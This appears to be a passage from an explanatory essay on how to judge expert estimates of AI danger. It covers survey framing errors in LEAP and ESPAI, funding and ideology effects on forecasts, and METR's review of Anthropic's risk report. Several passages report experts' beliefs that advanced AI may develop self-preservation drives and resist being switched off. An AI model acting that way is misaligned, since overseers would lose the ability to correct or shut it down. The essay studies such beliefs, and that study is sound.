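Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 20% to say so if it didn't. Overall, she should then expect a share of 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, to say it happened. If she instead gives 23% as the expected share, with the same assumptions about the panel, she believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The expected share and her own probability are certain to match only if she expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

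titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these illustrative percentages in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). He adds that the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, so the best answer was the average of the possible shares, here 36%. Under absolute error it would be 20%, the share in the more likely world. He doubts that many panellists worked this out partway through a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question.

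Yarrow Bouchard (2025) was the first to raise the problem, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and compared it with an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning, and in practice his chance would be much higher.

Karger, who co-wrote the LEAP report, at first defended calling the results probabilities, but later agreed that the team should have included the words "best matching" and said it would add them. His defence was that nobody can objectively settle which scenario has come true, so the institute planned to score forecasters against the panel's later judgment and reward accuracy. He also told titotal that the question helps separate one stubborn expert's opinion from what that expert thinks colleagues will conclude. titotal accepts that a survey needs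 some questions that organisers can score, but also wanted a direct question about each panellist's own probability. Without one, a panellist who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI can give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and announcement. In the new wording, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but the result is still not fully reliable, because some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. The original version has also continued to circulate, for example in a blog post that December in which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave the figure as a 23% chance.

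Karger objected that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that it does not invalidate the rest of the report, though he considers the affected question one of the few about AI progress in general. The direction of the error gives no reason to suspect the institute's motives. One of the report's main findings was that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. If panellists answered the question as written, their real probability of rapid progress was probably below 23%, and reporting a lower figure would have sharpened that contrast.

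Bouchard originally complained that the slow scenario was so advanced that it could make fast progress seem normal. Murphy and colleagues had summarised it as a plateau close to current abilities, but it included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Giving half the panel a less advanced slow scenario would show whether the starting point affected the answers.

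### Summaries that go beyond the results

The Forecasting Research Institute's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids the main LEAP error, but the report's heading leaves out a condition. In spring 2026 the institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did, and the experts' median year was 2050. A heading in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI without stating that assumption.

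The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). They put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which implies about a 60% chance by then. The date with even odds therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The paragraph under the heading does state the condition, so anyone who reads it can make the correction.

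The same post also describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful, non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote describes it as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, a higher standard of skill.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, made a different complaint about an earlier LEAP summary. In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters expected this soonest, with a median of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on progress in automated forecasting.

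Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares this with the full report, in which many forecasters doubted that the milestone would mean much. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgment. Organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Superforecasters were among those who raised these points most explicitly.

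Good Judgment has a commercial reason to play down machines that might replace its forecasters, but anyone can check the quotations, and they support a limited complaint. The blog post reported the dates correctly and noted that people debate the achievement's significance, but it left out the reasons, and "bullish" suggests enthusiasm that many superforecasters did not express. The argument continued after the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on the test. According to *The Copier Line*, Good Judgment replied three weeks later that the human scores were two years old.

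### Does asking for a probability impose a view?

Some critics object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. In their own mid-2024 survey, they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and only 3.4% fell under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

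The headline result that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks is compatible with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her main worry, perhaps because she considers misinformation almost certain. The open question also shapes the answers, because respondents name one worry without rating how likely or serious any risk is.

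The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4% (somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category), about the same as the share for malicious use. It would be wrong to count everyone in these groups as worried about extinction, but a team with a different outlook could have combined some of the categories and reported a different headline result from the same answers.

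Grace gives two reasons for asking for probabilities even when they are unreliable. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and a survey can show whether that is true. Policy also depends on guesses about the future, and she would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

Her first reason is the stronger one. ESPAI is good evidence that serious concern exists among AI researchers, even if their numbers are inaccurate. The second reason justifies asking them, but it does not show that 5% is a good estimate. The survey also asked about more ordinary dangers. Among respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. The full results include these worries alongside the extinction figures, although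 news stories may mention only extinction.

Grace concedes that the word "extinction" can mislead, because the questions also covered disempowerment and some respondents wrote about outcomes in which people survive. She says it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

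## Trace the money and the employers

Every survey, panel and report on AI danger has a funder, and many of the experts who contribute work for organisations that could gain or lose from the results. A funding effect is a statistical link between who pays for research and what it concludes. Nobody appears to have measured one across assessments of AI danger. The best guide to its likely size comes from medicine and economics, where researchers have compared large numbers of studies or checked old forecasts against events.

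### How large the effect is elsewhere

Medicine has the most data on how funding relates to findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

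Single samples can show bigger gaps. The cancer-drug study that Goldman cites gives a gap of roughly 1.5 on the same scale. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, including 35 intervention studies. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

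On the usual quality checks, the Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how sponsored and other trials assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored trials were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored trials matched their results less often. Sound methods in a report therefore don't rule out a funding effect. A funding effect doesn't prove distortion either, because companies may mostly sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work.

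A reader also can't work out how far to discount a particular result from the size of a funding effect alone. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies report success for 60% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A reported success then doubles the odds that a drug works. The average success rate is 45%, so if sponsored studies report success 1.27 times as often, their average is about 57%. Sponsorship could produce that average by raising both rates in proportion, to 76% and 38%, in which case a reported success still doubles the odds. It could also produce the same average by raising only the rate for drugs that don't work, to 54%, in which case a reported success multiplies the odds by just 1.1.

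Economists can go further than medical researchers because they can compare a forecast with what happened. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their future budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, according to NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). The bias was larger in booms. Frankel and Schreger, in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that eurozone governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits exceeded the 3% of GDP that the fiscal rules allowed, wrongly forecasting that their deficits would soon return within that limit.

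International bodies show similar patterns. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examined the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. An earlier version, *The Politics of IMF Forecasts* (2007), notes that the United States is the Fund's major shareholder. Countries that owed the Fund a lot of money also received lower inflation forecasts. The researchers call this "defensive forecasting", since a lender looks better when its borrowers seem to be doing well.

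Bias seems to depend partly on who makes the forecast. Frankel and Schreger found less of it in eurozone countries where an independent fiscal institution supplied the forecasts. Starting in 2000, Chile had independent expert panels estimate long-run trends, and its official forecasts were not too optimistic afterwards, even in booms. Frankel's results also suggest that bias grows as forecasts reach further ahead. Extending his three-year trend to 2100 would be a stretch, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has even less reason than a finance ministry to fear an embarrassing correction.

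### How money changes findings

A sponsor can affect a finding without telling anyone what to conclude. It can fund one question and leave another unstudied, choose researchers whose approach suits it, control the data, or decide what gets published. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Only one had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. Self-censorship is harder to document. A researcher who hopes for another grant, or for continued access to a company's models, may soften their wording without being asked.

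Funders can bias a whole field by choosing which researchers to support, even if every researcher is honest. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), using a computer model and a case from the history of medicine. In the 1980s, some heart researchers judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent deaths. Drug companies funded researchers who used this measure. In 1989, a large trial that tested survival directly found that 7.7% of patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

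In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists test a treatment using different methods, some of which happen to overrate the sponsor's product. The sponsor funds the scientists who use those methods, so they can run more experiments and produce more of the shared evidence. Because universities reward productive scientists, newcomers also tend to adopt the funded scientists' methods. The community comes to favour the sponsor's product even though no one changes their view for money.

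A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one study a year. Half use method A, which favours the product 70% of the time, and half use method B, which favours it 40% of the time, so 55% of studies are favourable. A sponsor then gives each researcher who uses A enough money to publish three studies a year. They now produce 150 of the 200 studies, and 62.5% of all studies are favourable. If universities fill posts in proportion to publications, three quarters of the next generation will use A, and with the same funding 67% of that generation's studies will be favourable. In the generation after that, 90% will use A. Even if the sponsor then stopped the funding, 67% of studies would still be favourable.

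Holman and Bruner conclude that one remedy, an independent funder that rewards merit, may make the bias worse, because the sponsor has already helped the researchers with the best records. In the example, a neutral body that awarded grants in proportion to past publications would give three quarters of its first grants to users of A.

The model applies to AI in both directions. A charity that fears human extinction from AI will tend to fund people who already study that risk, which lets them hold more workshops, train more students and publish more forecasts. A company that wants its products judged on usefulness can do the same for researchers who measure usefulness. Declarations of interest, which the IPCC requires of its authors, would not reveal either process, because no expert has changed their mind. Political belief can also sort researchers this way, even when no money is involved.

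### Philanthropic money and the AI Impacts survey

One funder has supported much of the work behind the best-known numbers on AI danger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Effective Altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, has partly funded AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI. It also helped fund LEAP, as Murphy and colleagues disclose, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

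Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected funding from Effective Altruist organisations had influenced how ESPAI framed its questions about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that respondents had to assume for some of them that machines able to outperform people at every task would be built. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

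Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think. In her later FAQ, she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please funders. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

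This is a good reply to the charge that AI Impacts slanted its results to get grants, but not to the charge that funders chose AI Impacts because of the questions it asks. If money is easier to find for surveys about AI and extinction than for surveys about something else, the public will hear more about extinction even if every survey is well run. Dietterich's and Mitchell's objections concern this kind of choice, and neither depends on Grace's motives.

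But the evidence that the choice inflated the 5% median is weak. Dietterich's point about assuming advanced machines applies to the question on "extremely bad" outcomes, but the main extinction question asked about AI advances in general and had the same 5% median. Other projects with the same funder have also produced results that an alarmist would not want. LEAP, for example, found that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group forecast annual US economic growth of 2.5%, only slightly above the usual forecasts. There is clearer evidence that the funder increased the number of forecasts about transformative AI than that it influenced the answers.

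### What AI developers gain

An AI company can gain either from playing down the danger or from making its products sound powerful. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the most advanced laboratories had forecast human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. A reader therefore can't tell from the motive alone which way to adjust a company's statement. It helps to ask what the document is for. A safety report that could trigger the company's own restrictions gives it a reason to understate the danger, while a pitch to investors often gives it a reason to overstate how powerful its products are.

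AI companies can also fund the tests that experts use as evidence. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

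None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. The late disclosure mattered because readers had spent six weeks treating the benchmark as independent of the companies whose models it tested. LEAP later asked its panel to predict FrontierMath scores, so a funder's influence over a test can also affect expert forecasts, even in a survey whose organisers have no tie to the funder.

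### METR and Anthropic's August risk report

The most detailed recent case concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Faster research matters to assessments of danger because it leaves less time to find and fix problems. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two seemed plausible.

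METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version during an eleven-week investigation. It calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for accelerated research in Anthropic's own safety policy. Five days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

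The public and private versions give almost the same numbers, but readers of the public version saw a firm statement on the reassuring side of a round number and could not see the doubt attached to it. Eurozone governments' forecasts were similarly most optimistic when a rule put them under pressure. Anthropic writes its own threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the changes since the previous report. One case can't establish a pattern, but METR (2026) had also found a mistake in the reassuring direction in the February report, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

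METR gives its own estimate in the second document it published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

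Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is believable, because such details would help competitors, but a company would also say this if the details were embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason is true. METR kept the right to say where redactions affected its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes worse terms for a METR review published two weeks earlier, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely, although it made no redactions.

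METR has interests too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and needs the company's cooperation for future work. Those ties would favour a lenient verdict. An organisation that exists to study dangerous AI capabilities may also attract more attention and donations when it finds them. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data, which counts against a bias towards finding danger.

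### People who resign

Former employees seem like ideal witnesses because they have seen inside a company and no longer depend on it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

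When someone gives up a well-paid job, it is good evidence that they mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. People who leave may have quarrelled with a manager, and a public warning can help them find work in advocacy or research on AI risk. Some also keep shares in their old employer, which gives them a reason not to damage it. People who stay have salaries and shares to protect, or may believe they can do more good inside. Not all leavers speak freely. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms.

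Resignations are also a selected sample, since journalists rarely report on employees who are content. Suppose a company has 200 people working on safety, and 2% of them would publicly resign in protest each year even if it were careful. Four such resignations a year would be normal, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the company from two. A former employee's specific claims are more useful than the resignation itself. Robinson was in a position to know how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, and other staff or documents could confirm or contradict what he says about them. Coxon's warning about extinction depends much more on judgment. Such warnings also came from people who had not left. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

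### Comparing employers on the same question

The most direct test for a funding effect is to ask people with different employers or funders the same question and compare their answers. LEAP allows this comparison by employer. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Karger and colleagues asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers and superforecasters the same economic questions, and found much more disagreement within each group than between groups. In ESPAI, industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate for extinction.

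These results make a large employer effect on beliefs about AI progress unlikely, but they could miss a moderate one. Suppose a panel has 40 people from industry and 40 from universities, and individual answers to a probability question have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

25 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 5.6 points,

so the gap would have to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual level. The comparisons in LEAP's first three surveys and in the economic study also concern progress and its effects, and an employee could be candid about those while playing down the danger of her employer's products. ESPAI did ask about danger, but its "industry" category included people at many firms with no stake in the most advanced models, and its medians tend to land on round numbers.

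A clear gap would still not show which side was biased. If AI company staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and academics put it at 10%, the staff may be protecting their employers, or the academics may have absorbed the fears of the charities that fund them. The staff may also know about safeguards that outsiders have not seen. People choose their jobs partly by what they believe, so the two groups may have differed before anyone paid them. And if both groups said 5%, a shared influence could have shifted both estimates equally. Budget forecasts don't have this problem because they can eventually be checked against the actual budget.

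Giving outsiders access to private evidence can help show whether they disagree with insiders because of information or interests. If insiders hold a different view because they know more, outsiders who see the same data should move towards that view. METR's investigation came close to testing this on the speed of research. Its team had expected little acceleration, but after seeing Anthropic's internal figures, it reached an estimate near the company's private one. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement came from information outsiders could not see. A cleaner test would record outsiders' forecasts before and after they gain access, and include a question about catastrophe.

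## Test for ideology and group loyalty

Experts with no money at stake may still favour one side, because people who study a contested subject often hold strong political or moral views about it and tend to have colleagues who share them. As with experts from different employers, a gap between two camps' answers does not show what caused it. A better test is to give both camps the same evidence, or to change only a detail that shouldn't affect their answers, such as which party holds the presidency. Researchers outside AI have run several tests of this kind.

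### Immigration researchers with the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The teams' 1,253 estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

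On average, pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly raised support for welfare, and anti-immigration teams found that immigration slightly lowered it. The raw gap was small, but after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience, it equalled the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates. The teams could produce such a gap without falsifying anything, because they made different reasonable choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly net migration. Five such choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

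The result may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object to the adjustment for discipline. It compares teams within the same disciplinary category, so a team that is alone in its category adds nothing to the comparison. Four teams dropped out in this way, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

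Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient test of significance. Their critics found no effect in 81 of 84 models, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. These counts can't settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to include, and models that share a disputed choice tend to produce similar results. A more basic problem, raised by a commenter under the post, is that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare, so it is unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

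Borjas and Breznau had only nine anti-immigration teams and describe their evidence as exploratory, so it is safest to treat the ideological effect as unproven. The experiment does show that experts can get opposite answers from identical data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), who ran it, called the variation idiosyncratic in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. Wide disagreement among AI experts is therefore not in itself a sign of ideology.

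### Forecasters and credit analysts under different presidents

Firmer evidence comes from professionals who make the same kind of judgment under presidents of both parties. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) studied named forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey from 1986 to 2023. They used political donations, voter registrations and government jobs to identify 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. The table gives each group's average forecasts of economic growth two quarters ahead.

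| President's party | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% |

Republican forecasters were more optimistic about GDP growth only under Republican presidents. In a later version of the study, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) estimated the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and found that Republican forecasters were less accurate under Republican presidents. That gap is about 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). In that article, Lakdawala says Republican economists genuinely believe tax cuts do more for growth. Their forecasts also rose when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. Politics seems to have affected these forecasts through sincere beliefs about the economy, so asking the forecasters whether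 they were being honest would not have exposed the bias.

The researchers found no such gap for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which a forecaster combines a prior belief with a signal from the data. In its simplest form,

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal,

where the weight w is close to 1 when the data are noisy and close to 0 when they are precise. Two forecasters who see the same signal will differ by w times the gap between their priors. If their priors for growth are 2% and 4%, their forecasts will differ by 0.4 points when w is 0.2, and by 1.8 points when w is 0.9. Growth is harder to forecast than the other three variables, so prior beliefs matter more. Evidence about human extinction from AI is far noisier than any economic data, so on this model extinction is where experts' prior beliefs should matter most. Experts could agree closely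 about next year's AI systems and still be far apart on extinction.

Credit analysts show a smaller effect. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019) studied 557 analysts at the three main rating agencies, who covered 1,984 American firms between 2000 and 2018. Among analysts rating the same firm in the same quarter, those who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings by an extra 0.013 notches a quarter, or about a fifth of a notch over a four-year presidency (one notch is a single step on the scale, such as from BB to BB−). Democratic and Republican analysts diverged sharply around the unexpected result of the 2016 election. Party made no difference to the ratings of firms that depend little on the wider economy, which suggests that the analysts disagreed about the president's effect on the economy.

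These two studies cover one country with two entrenched parties. Kay and colleagues could classify only about half the forecasters, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura used voter records from only Illinois, New Jersey and New York City. Their method is also hard to apply to AI experts, because no register records their allegiances and no election suddenly puts one side in charge.

Another design would be easier to apply to AI experts. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, asked economists to rate statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each. Agreement fell when they replaced a mainstream source with a less mainstream one, or removed the source. Yet 82% of the participants had said that only a statement's content should matter. A researcher could show AI experts the same finding about a failed safety test, attributing it to an AI company for some and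 to a safety charity for others. Any gap between the two groups' ratings would then come from the name.

### Field's survey of AI experts

For AI, the evidence on group outlook is mostly correlational. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large AI conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

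The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. The belief that catastrophic risks are overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will also pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people with a good knowledge of "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

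Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research. The correlation of −0.23 is also modest and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). People can also consider an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

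A few safety researchers could have produced much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of respondents, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On the statement that risks are overstated, they scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that the two things were unrelated within each group. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

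−0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ −0.17,

which is about three quarters of the reported figure. The 1.5 is an assumption, but a plausible one for people who work in the field.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. This does not support the idea that knowledge makes people more concerned, though five minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

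A sceptic could interpret the same survey in the opposite way. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so perhaps people fear AI because they know less about how it works. The survey can't rule out either explanation.

### Why belief and membership go together

Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers think AI is very dangerous. If half of those 100 join safety organisations, and 2% of the other 900 do, the organisations will have 50 members who hold this view and 18 who don't. About 74% of members will think AI is very dangerous, compared with 10% of all the researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

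The same 74% could arise if people joined at random and then adopted their colleagues' opinions. A third factor, such as a taste for abstract argument, could also lead people both to join and to worry. Selection can make a group more sceptical too. If forecasters who come to think the risk is high leave general forecasting to work on AI safety, those who remain will be more sceptical on average, even if none of them feels pressure to be.

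To test whether joining a group changes people's views, a fellowship programme could record applicants' estimates of AI danger before admission, then follow both those it admitted and those it narrowly rejected. If only the admitted applicants became more worried, membership probably caused the change, but through either good arguments or pressure to conform.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

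The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks) and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the Effective Altruism community suggested the concerned experts.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median concerned participant put in 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

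| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
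| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Months of debate in the XPT had also changed few minds, but this project identified the disagreements more clearly. Both groups thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century and saw a large chance of severe harm over the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

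These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from cases where a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

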